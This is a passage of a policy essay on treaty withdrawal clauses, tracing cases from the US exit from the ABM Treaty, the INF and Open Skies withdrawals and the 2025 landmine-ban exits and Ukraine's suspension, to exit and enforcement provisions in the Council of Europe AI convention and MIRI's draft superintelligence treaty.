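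In a statement that Lavrov circulated at the United Nations, Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances (*Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, 2001). He called the decision mistaken but did not deny that such circumstances existed. He added that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defenses. Russia's parliament was angrier and voted 326 to 3 for a non-binding resolution against the withdrawal, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Announces Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, Outlines a 'New Triad'* (2002).

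Putin had little to gain from a legal dispute. He wanted closer relations with the United States and NATO and a binding agreement on nuclear cuts. The American missile defense system did not yet exist, and his defense minister called it "virtual". Even a finding that the American reasons were inadequate would not have kept the United States in the treaty.

Kirgis warned that if Russia did not object to the American justification, it might become a precedent for leaving other arms treaties with similar clauses. The precedent is weaker than he feared, because Putin accepted that the United States had the right to withdraw but rejected its reasons. Still, any government that wants to call a gradual change an extraordinary event can cite the American note, and the United States would find it awkward to object.

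### The six months

The United States appears to have kept to the treaty's main limits during the notice period. It began building the missile silos in Alaska on June 15, 2002, two days after the treaty ended, and scheduled a test of a ship's radar against a long-range target for August. Russia therefore had six months of warning, whereas North Korea claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one day's notice.

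Russia used part of that time to get its agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2001 Bush had announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He was prepared to do this unilaterally, and his administration did not want a traditional treaty with detailed rules, but Russia wanted the cuts to be legally binding. On May 24, 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty.

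The Russian parliament said that the new treaty and an accompanying declaration limited the damage from the withdrawal, according to armscontrol.ru's *What was new on STAR Site?*. The notice period may have helped bring about the treaty, since it gave the administration a reason to keep relations calm until the withdrawal took effect, but it was not the only cause. Secretary of State Colin Powell had said on the day of the announcement that the reductions would take "some legal form", and Bush had shown interest in a formal arrangement.

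### START II: a penalty announced in advance

Russia had tried to discourage the United States from withdrawing. In 1993 the two countries signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia ratified it on May 4, 2000, together with agreements clarifying the ABM Treaty (Bleek, 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*).

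Russia's START II ratification law, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, listed six kinds of extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave the treaty, including an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This condition was more precise than the usual supreme-interest clause because everyone could tell whether it had been met. The law did not bind the United States, but the American government could see from it what Russia might do.

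Russia never needed to use this ground. Under Article 9 of the same law, START II could not take effect until the United States had ratified the related agreements of 1997, including those on the ABM Treaty, and the United States did not ratify them. On June 14, 2002, one day after the American exit, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound to refrain from actions that would defeat START II's purpose, a limited duty that a state has when it has accepted a treaty that is not yet in force. In its statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), the ministry blamed both the withdrawal and the American failure to ratify.

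Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called Russia's renunciation of the treaty more symbolic than substantive. American officials had already set START II aside and were planning deeper cuts than it required. The Bush administration no longer valued the treaty much, so Russia's threat to abandon it did little to deter the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Abandoning START II also benefited Russia by allowing it to keep land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

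### The long-term consequences

The immediate arms race that some critics feared did not follow. At a press conference in December 2001, the arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione warned that Russia might have as many as 4,000 deployed strategic warheads by the end of the decade if relations deteriorated. Instead, Russia and the United States continued to reduce their deployed forces under later treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT seven months after the American withdrawal took effect, but it gave other reasons, so the American example probably had little influence on its decision.

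The withdrawal had other harmful effects later. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defenses and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. That account is partly self-serving, because some of the work had Soviet origins, but missile defense was clearly one reason for the program.

The United States gained less protection from withdrawal than supporters had hoped. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site, though the treaty would have prohibited placing them there or using them to defend the whole country. An advocate of missile defense, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in 2026, still complained that successive administrations had failed to build defenses against Russia and China. President Trump had ordered such defenses, including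 interceptors in space, in January 2025. Putin's assurance in 2001 that Russia faced no threat reflected the limited system then planned. The six-month notice period could not protect Russia against what a later president might build.

### The Moscow Treaty drops the test

The Moscow Treaty had a much simpler withdrawal clause. Either party could leave "in exercising its national sovereignty" on three months' written notice, without having to identify extraordinary events, decide that its supreme interests were in danger or give reasons.

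In his message to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Bush emphasized flexibility and said the two countries no longer needed to regulate each other's every step. The Moscow Treaty's looser withdrawal clause fits that approach. It also avoided implying a restraint that Article XV of the ABM Treaty had failed to impose on the United States six months earlier. But it removed the duty to explain a withdrawal, which had at least given Biden and Putin a stated reason to criticize.

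The Moscow Treaty's easy exit also mattered little because each country had until December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to end, to reach the limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. A party could keep a larger force until then, so it had little need to withdraw. New START, which replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011 and imposed detailed limits and inspections, restored the supreme-interest test and the statement of events but kept the three-month notice period.

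### Who decides inside the withdrawing state?

Article XV left the decision to each party but did not specify which part of a government had to make it. The US Constitution requires the president to obtain the approval of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but it has no provision for ending one. Bush did not ask Congress to approve the withdrawal.

On June 11, 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect, Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, and 31 other members of the House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush. They argued that a treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. District Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on December 30 without ruling on that argument.

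The judge dismissed the case for two reasons. First, the members of Congress could not sue because they had suffered no personal injury; the power they claimed to have lost belonged to Congress as a whole. Second, the division of power over ending treaties was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. On the second point he followed four Supreme Court justices in *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court had also ordered that case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why.

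Bates stressed that Congress had not objected as a body. The House had voted 254 to 169 to block consideration of Kucinich's resolution asking Bush to seek its approval. In the Senate, Russell Feingold tried and failed to open a debate, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. Congress could have refused to pay for missile defenses or blocked the president's nominees. Bates noted that Russia might already have acted in reliance on the American notice. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

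The ruling left the constitutional question open, but in practice a president can withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval unless Congress acts to stop it. By contrast, the Russian law on START II required the Russian president to consult both chambers of parliament if an extraordinary event occurred, though it gave them no veto. A mandatory legislative vote would be a stronger check, because it could slow a withdrawal and force a government to defend its reasons in public. Foreign governments cannot rely on such a vote unless the treaty or the withdrawing state's law provides for it.

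### The INF Treaty: the other side's breach

The United States used another supreme-interest clause in 2019 to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its withdrawal clause closely followed Article XV of the ABM Treaty and required the same six months' notice.

This time the stated event was much more specific. The United States said that Russia had tested and deployed a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729. It had first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and the other NATO governments supported its finding in December 2018. Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometers and accused the United States of violations of its own. No neutral body settled the dispute, but inspectors could in principle have checked the missile's range.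 The alleged violation was also clearly related to the subject of the treaty.

The breach was probably not the only motive, since President Trump and his advisers also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles. That was a gradual strategic change like those cited in 2001. A state with two reasons for leaving will naturally cite in its notice the one that best fits the withdrawal clause.

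On February 2, 2019, the United States gave notice and suspended its own obligations because of the alleged breach. Russia suspended its obligations in response. The treaty's limits therefore lapsed during the six-month notice period, whereas in 2002 they had largely held until the withdrawal took effect. The 2019 withdrawal took effect on August 2, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. If the accusation was true, suspension was fair, because the United States should not have had to keep a promise that Russia was breaking. But an unproven accusation can also cut short the protection that a notice period provides.

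### Open Skies: a conference without a veto

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, has no supreme-interest test. A member may leave on six months' notice, but Canada and Hungary, which keep the treaty's official texts, must convene a conference of the parties between 30 and 60 days after receiving the notice. The conference considers how the withdrawal will affect the treaty.

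The United States gave notice on May 22, 2020, that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. Its main complaint was that Russia had restricted observation flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near the Georgian border. The parties met by video on July 6. Many European members shared the complaint but wanted the United States to stay, because the flights gave countries without advanced satellites their own information about Russian forces. The conference could not reject the American reasons or delay the exit, and the United States left on November 22.

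Congress had tried to slow this exit with a December 2019 law that required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice under the treaty. The administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement unconstitutionally restricted the president. Congress had acted as a body before this withdrawal, which it had not done in 2002, but the United States still withdrew.

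Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass information from flights over Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left the treaty in December 2021. The conference had given the other members an early chance to discuss the consequences of the American exit, but they could not keep either country in the treaty.

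## The landmine ban: an exit that is barred during war

The ABM and INF treaties let a party leave on six months' notice, even if it was at war. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, lets a state leave for any reason it is willing to explain, but the withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is fighting a war.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. Each party to the Ottawa Treaty undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines, according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. By mid-2025 it had 166 parties, but Russia, China and the United States had never joined.

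### Why war blocks the exit

Under Article 20, a withdrawing state must notify the other parties, the UN Security Council and the UN secretary-general, who is the convention's depositary. It must give a "full explanation" of its reasons, but those reasons do not have to meet a supreme-interest test. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

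Suppose Country A gives notice of withdrawal on January 1. If it is at peace on July 1, it leaves the convention and may lay mines in a war that starts on July 2. If the war starts on June 30, Country A remains bound until the war ends, even though it gave notice in peacetime.

Article 20 prevents states from leaving the landmine ban during war, when an enemy advancing across their territory would most tempt them to use mines. The GATT's security exception, by contrast, lists war among the circumstances that can release a state from its duties. A ban on mines would protect few people if it ended when fighting began, whereas a trade agreement can serve most of its purpose in peacetime.

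Human Rights Watch (2025) points out that the mine ban's words "under any circumstances" come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But that treaty has an ordinary supreme-interest clause, so a party at war could leave it on 90 days' notice. The negotiators of the mine ban therefore barred parties from leaving during a war.

The bar depends on whether an armed conflict exists, not on how a government sees its own interests, so it is not self-judging. But the convention does not appoint anyone to decide whether such a conflict exists. When the secretary-general announced dates for the recent withdrawals, he made them subject to the armed-conflict condition and did not say whether it applied.

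Article 17 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) combines a similar bar on withdrawal during war with a supreme-interest test and twelve months' notice. Finke notes that no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty and no party has used Article 17. Its strictness has so far placed little burden on the governments bound by it, because none of them had nuclear weapons to give up.

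### Five exits in peacetime

Five states that border Russia withdrew from the Ottawa Convention in 2025 and 2026. The United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*, the official record of disarmament treaties, gives the dates of notice and effect:

| State | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
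| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Lithuania gave the fullest military explanation. In its notice, which appears in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), it argued that mines would slow an invading army, reinforce Lithuania's other barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It also drew a lesson from Ukraine, whose membership in the convention had not stopped Russia from using mines extensively on Ukrainian territory.

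Latvia destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010. According to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), it now thought that no alternative could replace what mines add to a defense. Estonia's note, in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cited "exceptional circumstances" and called the withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response to an acute and ongoing threat". This wording is close to that of a supreme-interest clause, although Article 20 did not require such wording.

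Poland complained of a "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" in the notice reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025). It had told the other parties at a meeting in Geneva in June that disarmament "cannot be one-sided". The complaint fits Russia better than Belarus, which Poland also named as a threat in the notice, because Belarus has belonged to the convention since 2003.

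Finland explained its withdrawal in three sentences. According to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), the country had to be ready for long and large-scale warfare and wanted to bring mines back into its arsenal. The notice did not mention Russia. It is hard to call this a full explanation, but the UN circulated the notice the next day and gave a date for the withdrawal, as it had for the others.

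All five states would probably have passed a good-faith review, since Russia had invaded one neighbor and they had reason to fear it might attack another, but no one carried one out. The convention's parties, including the five states, met in Geneva from December 1 to 5, 2025, about three weeks before the first withdrawals took effect. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) "noted with regret" that the five had decided to leave, and recorded their promises to respect the laws of war and keep supporting mine clearance.

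The regret appears to have been the main negative consequence of leaving. In 2026 a committee of Estonia's parliament introduced a bill to permit transfers of mines (Riigikogu, *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*). The convention's president issued a statement in response to reports that Poland might produce mines and lay them along its borders (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*).

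The states that left still have some duties concerning mines. Lithuania, for example, remains a party to an older protocol that restricts how armies may use mines, and it promised to fence, mark and record its minefields. But according to Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, customary law probably would not still hold a state like Finland or Lithuania to the ban itself.

### Ukraine's suspension

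Ukraine could not leave in this way, because Article 20 would have kept it in the convention until its war with Russia ended. It had joined in 2005 and had been slow to destroy the mines it inherited from the Soviet Union. Its reported stockpile fell from 6.4 million in 2006 to 3.4 million in 2020. Ukraine wrote to the depositary in 2016 and 2018 about the problems Russian aggression was causing for its membership. In *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two Ukrainian defense ministry lawyers writing in a personal capacity, maintain that no reaction followed.

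On June 29, 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from the convention. The government then proposed a law to suspend the convention instead. Parliament passed it on July 15, with 299 of the 334 members present in favor and none against, and the law entered into force two days later. The process took a matter of days and involved no public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

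Ukraine notified the UN on July 18 that it had suspended the landmine convention "as of July 17, 2025". Its one-sentence message, printed in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only in general terms.

The Ukrainian law and its accompanying papers contain the fuller argument. The mine ban does not mention suspension, so Ukraine turned to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental changes of circumstances. It said it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argued that it could not have foreseen that Russia would break that promise with an invasion on this scale. According to the explanatory note, Russia's leaders intended to destroy the Ukrainian nation.

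Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that the ministry also argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage and restricted Ukraine's right of self-defense. The government preferred suspension to withdrawal partly because it intended to comply again once the threat passed.

### The objections

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland formally objected on October 17, 2025, Norway on October 20 and Colombia on December 4. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. The Swiss government considered the suspension incompatible with international law, according to the Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025).

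The most convincing objection to suspension is based on Article 20, which delays the withdrawal of a state at war until the war ends. That delay would have no effect if the state could suspend the convention in the meantime. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* calls suspension a "back door" for this reason.

Ukraine's claim is also hard to fit within the strict conditions of Article 62. Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine may not have foreseen this war but could have foreseen some war, and that it joined a treaty written for wars. This argument works better against Ukraine's claim about the invasion than against its claim about the Budapest Memorandum, because a government can expect wars in general and still trust one neighbor's promise. But Article 62 also requires that the change radically transform the duties still to be performed. Ukraine's duty not to use mines is the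 same as it was in 2005, although obeying it has become far more dangerous.

Human Rights Watch also cites Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which it reads as excluding the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62. This argument is weaker than it looks because Article 73 does not settle how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. It may prevent Ukraine from invoking Article 62, but it does not show that other rules forbid a suspension.

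The procedure was also irregular, because Ukraine gave no reasons in its message and the suspension began without the usual three-month wait for objections. Ukraine could argue that the matter was urgent, but the full-scale invasion had begun more than three years earlier.

In December 2025 the parties, meeting in Geneva, affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine "as a State Party" to engage further and invited it to a continuing dialogue, but imposed no penalty. The meeting's final report does not list Ukraine as a participant, though Ukraine had submitted an updated plan for clearing mines, which the parties welcomed.

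The meeting's finding makes it much harder for another government to cite Ukraine's suspension as an accepted precedent. Zavorotko and Plotnikov were right, though, that the meeting is not a court. They had argued beforehand that it could not rule on violations and that its opinion would carry little authority with Ukraine.

As of December 3, 2026, Ukraine still said that it had suspended the convention for the length of the war, and Canada, the UN and legal experts still said that the treaty did not allow this, according to Global Rift. Three days earlier, the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had said that all use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, must be condemned (ICRC, 2026).

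The suspension's effect on the battlefield is less clear. In October 2025 Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote that they had no information that Ukraine had actually used the mines. A month later Demining EOD Tech's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) relayed the findings of the research group Mine Action Review, which accused Ukraine of committing grave breaches by using them. Ukraine had earlier begun investigating reports that its forces fired mines around the city of Izium in 2022, three years before the suspension.

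### What the bar does to a state's choices

A bar on wartime withdrawal gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave early. If it waits too long, Article 20 makes it fight the whole war without the banned weapon, whereas an ordinary six-month notice clause would do so for at most six months. By mid-2025, Ukraine's neighbors could see from its war with Russia that this might mean years.

None of the five states mentioned this calculation in its notice. They also had a simpler reason to act early: an army needs time to buy mines and train soldiers to use them. The bar on wartime withdrawal probably made waiting look riskier, but the five might well have left in 2025 under any withdrawal clause.

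Ukraine first announced a withdrawal, then chose suspension, which the convention does not provide for. Under an ordinary withdrawal clause, it could have given notice in July 2025 and left lawfully in January 2026, and the other parties would have had six months' warning and an explanation. The wartime bar was meant to prevent hasty exits, but it led Ukraine to a suspension that the other parties learned of only after it had begun.

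But the outcome would have been different if the clause had allowed Ukraine to leave. The other parties still regard Ukraine as a member, and it still has a duty to clear mines. It also says it will resume compliance, which a state leaving under Article 20 does not have to promise.

### Is the bar justified?

The main argument for barring withdrawal during war is that mines harm people who have no say in whether they are laid. Norwegian People's Aid reports that civilians made up 90 percent of recorded casualties in 2024, and almost half of those civilians were children. Mines also keep killing after a war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020. A government facing defeat may discount these later deaths, so it makes sense for a state to bind itself in advance. Norway (2025) told the other parties that disarmament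 conventions "are not commitments that apply only in peacetime".

The argument against the bar is that it can hold the victim of an invasion to a rule that does not bind the invader. Russia never joined the convention and used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that Ukrainians do not believe the weapon is useless, because they watched Russian minefields stop their own army's offensive. They argue that Ukraine had to choose between using mines to stop the Russian army and letting it advance and mine the land anyway, without keeping records.

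This is a serious objection, but according to a joint statement by Mine Action Review and other groups, the negotiators meant the ban to apply even to a victim of aggression whose enemy uses mines. They could have made the ban reciprocal. Many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas, reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. A similar rule for mines would have released Ukraine from the ban, but it would also have led to more mines in what was already one of the most heavily mined countries in the world.

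The bar on withdrawing during war is easier to defend for landmines than for a weapon that could decide a war. Ukraine's allies could supply other means of slowing an attack, and much of the harm from Ukrainian mines would fall on Ukrainians. If keeping a promise meant likely defeat, few governments would keep it just because a clause delayed their withdrawal, and many would refuse to join a treaty with such a clause.

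## Escape clauses in drafts of an AI treaty

Advanced AI may turn out to be capable of deciding a war. A government that believed this would hesitate to join a treaty it could not leave. The first binding treaty on AI does not address this problem because its negotiators left national security out of it. Two recent proposals for limiting the most capable AI systems address it in very different ways.

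### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not require them to limit how capable AI becomes.

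Article 3 of the text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in English and French, leaves out three kinds of activity:

- Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests. It must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions when it carries them out.
- Under Article 3(3), the convention does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
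- Under Article 3(4), national defense lies outside the convention altogether.

In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the security exclusion covers private companies as well as public bodies, but only to the extent that an activity relates to national security. If the police and an intelligence agency buy the same face-recognition system, the convention covers the police when they use it to find thieves, but not the agency when it uses it to find foreign spies. Other human rights treaties may still require the agency's use to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

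An exclusion of this kind goes further than an exception such as GATT Article XXI. When Russia restricted Ukrainian transit, the GATT's transit rules still applied, so Russia had to invoke the exception and a panel had to find an emergency. Under Article 3(2), a party owes no duty under the convention for activities linked to its national security, in peacetime or in war. It need not invoke anything, notify anyone, point to an emergency or regard the activity as necessary. Parties' mandatory reports under Article 24 cover only what they do to apply the convention, so other governments may never learn what a party has left out.

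Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", and SecurityWeek warns that in tense times a state can call almost anything a matter of national security. "Blanket" is a little too strong, since the convention still covers ordinary policing. Article 3(2) also lacks the words "it considers", so another party could argue that a program for detecting welfare fraud, for example, has nothing to do with national security. But Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose. Without a court or panel to rule on them, each government will mostly decide for itself what counts as national security.

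European Union law does not close this gap. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to an EU proposal on EU Monitor.

Article 35 lets a party withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on January 10 would take effect on May 1. But a government has little need to withdraw for security reasons when its military and intelligence work is already outside the convention.

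The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified it on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On October 23 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but no other ratifications.

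Negotiators could not copy these exclusions into a treaty that limits the most capable AI. A government could escape the limit by moving its largest training runs into a defense program. Even if it did not, it could argue that a model still in training is not yet available for use, which would exempt the training that the treaty was meant to restrict.

### A draft that makes leaving costly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI expects that building it with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

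The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle verification.

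Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and copies the supreme-interest formula, then adds four burdens:

- The state must give the technical body twelve months' notice.
- During those months it must cooperate with efforts to certify that, once outside, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems.
- It must move all its large chip clusters, along with equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines, out of its territory and into approved hands, or permanently disable them.
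- After leaving, it remains exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which can include military strikes, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period to allow time for the certification and the removal of equipment. They note that the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice. They found no ready precedent for the removal, which they justify as a way to make an attack on the departing state less likely. They also fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow.

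The removal duty is much broader than the proposals to make states return nuclear supplies when they leave the NPT, because it also covers chips and machines that a state built itself. The return proposals would not have covered most of the important equipment in North Korea's nuclear program, which the country built itself. The removal duty also has a firmer legal basis than a demand made after withdrawal, because it applies during the notice period, when the state is still a party.

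Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice, citing North Korea. They describe the numbers in the draft as guesses that need more study. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

The draft omits the familiar requirement for a statement of extraordinary events. Under Article XV, the state must decide that such events have occurred, but it need not name them or notify the UN Security Council. The drafters may have thought that a state's reasons hardly matter once it has lost its chips. Still, the omission seems a mistake, because explaining the decision would take little effort and would give the other parties reasons they could test.

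An online version of the clause at If Anyone Builds It has the same terms but gives an international agency oversight of the surrendered equipment. In the 2025 report, the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, must approve whoever takes control of it. A third country might reasonably mind sending its chips to a place that two rivals had chosen.

### Is there still a right to leave?

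A state that complied with Article XV would escape the inspections and the restrictions on research, but it would lose the means to do most of what the agreement prohibits. It could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Article I lets only parties own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence, so the state would also lose the monitored facilities in which members may go on running existing AI models.

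The remaining right lets a state end its membership but not resume the forbidden activity. This is defensible if, as MIRI believes, superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. No country could then have a supreme interest in building it, and a normal exit clause would let a country endanger everybody else. A government that doubts this premise, however, would think the clause recognizes its sovereignty in one paragraph and removes most of it in the next.

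Even a government that accepts the MIRI draft's premises has reason to object to its withdrawal terms. Suppose Country A discovers that Country B is secretly training a prohibited system, and gives notice of withdrawal. Over the next twelve months, A must surrender its chips while B keeps its hidden ones. The withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban treaty was meant to protect against a similar danger. Under the MIRI draft, A would do better to stay in the treaty and ask the Executive Council to act, or to suspend its own obligations in response to B's breach under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

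Even if no one cheats, ordinary members might want to leave because of amendments they cannot block. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, while other parties may only suggest amendments. Withdrawal is usually a state's last protection against duties it never accepted, and the draft makes withdrawing very burdensome.

The burdens would also be uneven. A small country that imports its chips could probably not resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing. But the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because these inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council. If either announced its withdrawal and kept its chips, the other could impose sanctions on a nuclear power or threaten it with force. Article XV does not specify whether the withdrawal would still take effect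 after twelve months if the chips had not been moved.

Scher and colleagues suggest several stronger mechanisms that they did not include in their draft treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running, so that the others could disable a departing state's chips by refusing to renew it. Or the parties could place important data centers in third countries, which could seize the facilities. These mechanisms would restrain a great power better than a written duty, without requiring an attack. The serious risk is that a rival could use a kill switch in an ordinary dispute. A government that relied on AI for its hospitals or air defenses might refuse to join on those terms.

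### Force against a state outside the treaty

Article XII permits Protective Actions against any state or other actor, party or not, when credible evidence shows that it is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, a government must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the action to annex territory or bring about regime change, and it must publicly explain the action's purpose and the conditions for ending it. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

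A treaty almost certainly cannot authorize such force against a state that never joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The UN Charter also generally forbids states from using force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

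Scher and colleagues rely on self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to begin. Article XII of the draft would permit a strike much earlier, when a state was about to start a project that might later produce a dangerous system, perhaps by accident. If MIRI is right about the danger, the case for acting early is strong, but existing law does not treat training an AI model as an armed attack.

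The precedents in the commentary include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programs, but they don't establish a right to do so. The commentary also cites Resolution 1718 against North Korea as a precedent for continuing to pressure a state after it leaves a treaty. But the Security Council, not the NPT's members, adopted that resolution, which did not authorize force.

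The position of a former member is more open to argument. A state can consent to foreign military action on its territory, and Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide that some duties survive withdrawal. The other parties could therefore claim that a former member had consented in advance. But a government can normally revoke such consent, and it is doubtful that a government could give up that power permanently.

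Article XII could still have a political effect, because it would bind the parties not to retaliate against one another. An American strike on a data center in a third country would be less likely to start a wider war if China had agreed not to respond. The Security Council could lawfully authorize the strike. The United States and China are both permanent members, but Britain, France or Russia could veto their proposal.

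The draft also adds a partly self-judging clause. The attacking government decides whether its evidence is credible and whether the matter is too urgent for sanctions, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterward. If the United States or China had carried out the attack, it would help judge its own conduct. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. They included this power partly to deter violators and partly to limit its use. The limits are useful, but a false accusation under Article XII could do far more harm than a false claim of extraordinary events under Article XV.

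### Four months' notice

In July 2026, Finke took almost the opposite approach to withdrawal. He assumed a similar limit on computing power, with China and the members of NATO as parties, but did not assume that they could switch off one another's chips. The main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a state's reputation. He expected states to be more likely to violate the agreement if it left them too little freedom.

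He therefore recommends a term of only five years. During that time a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

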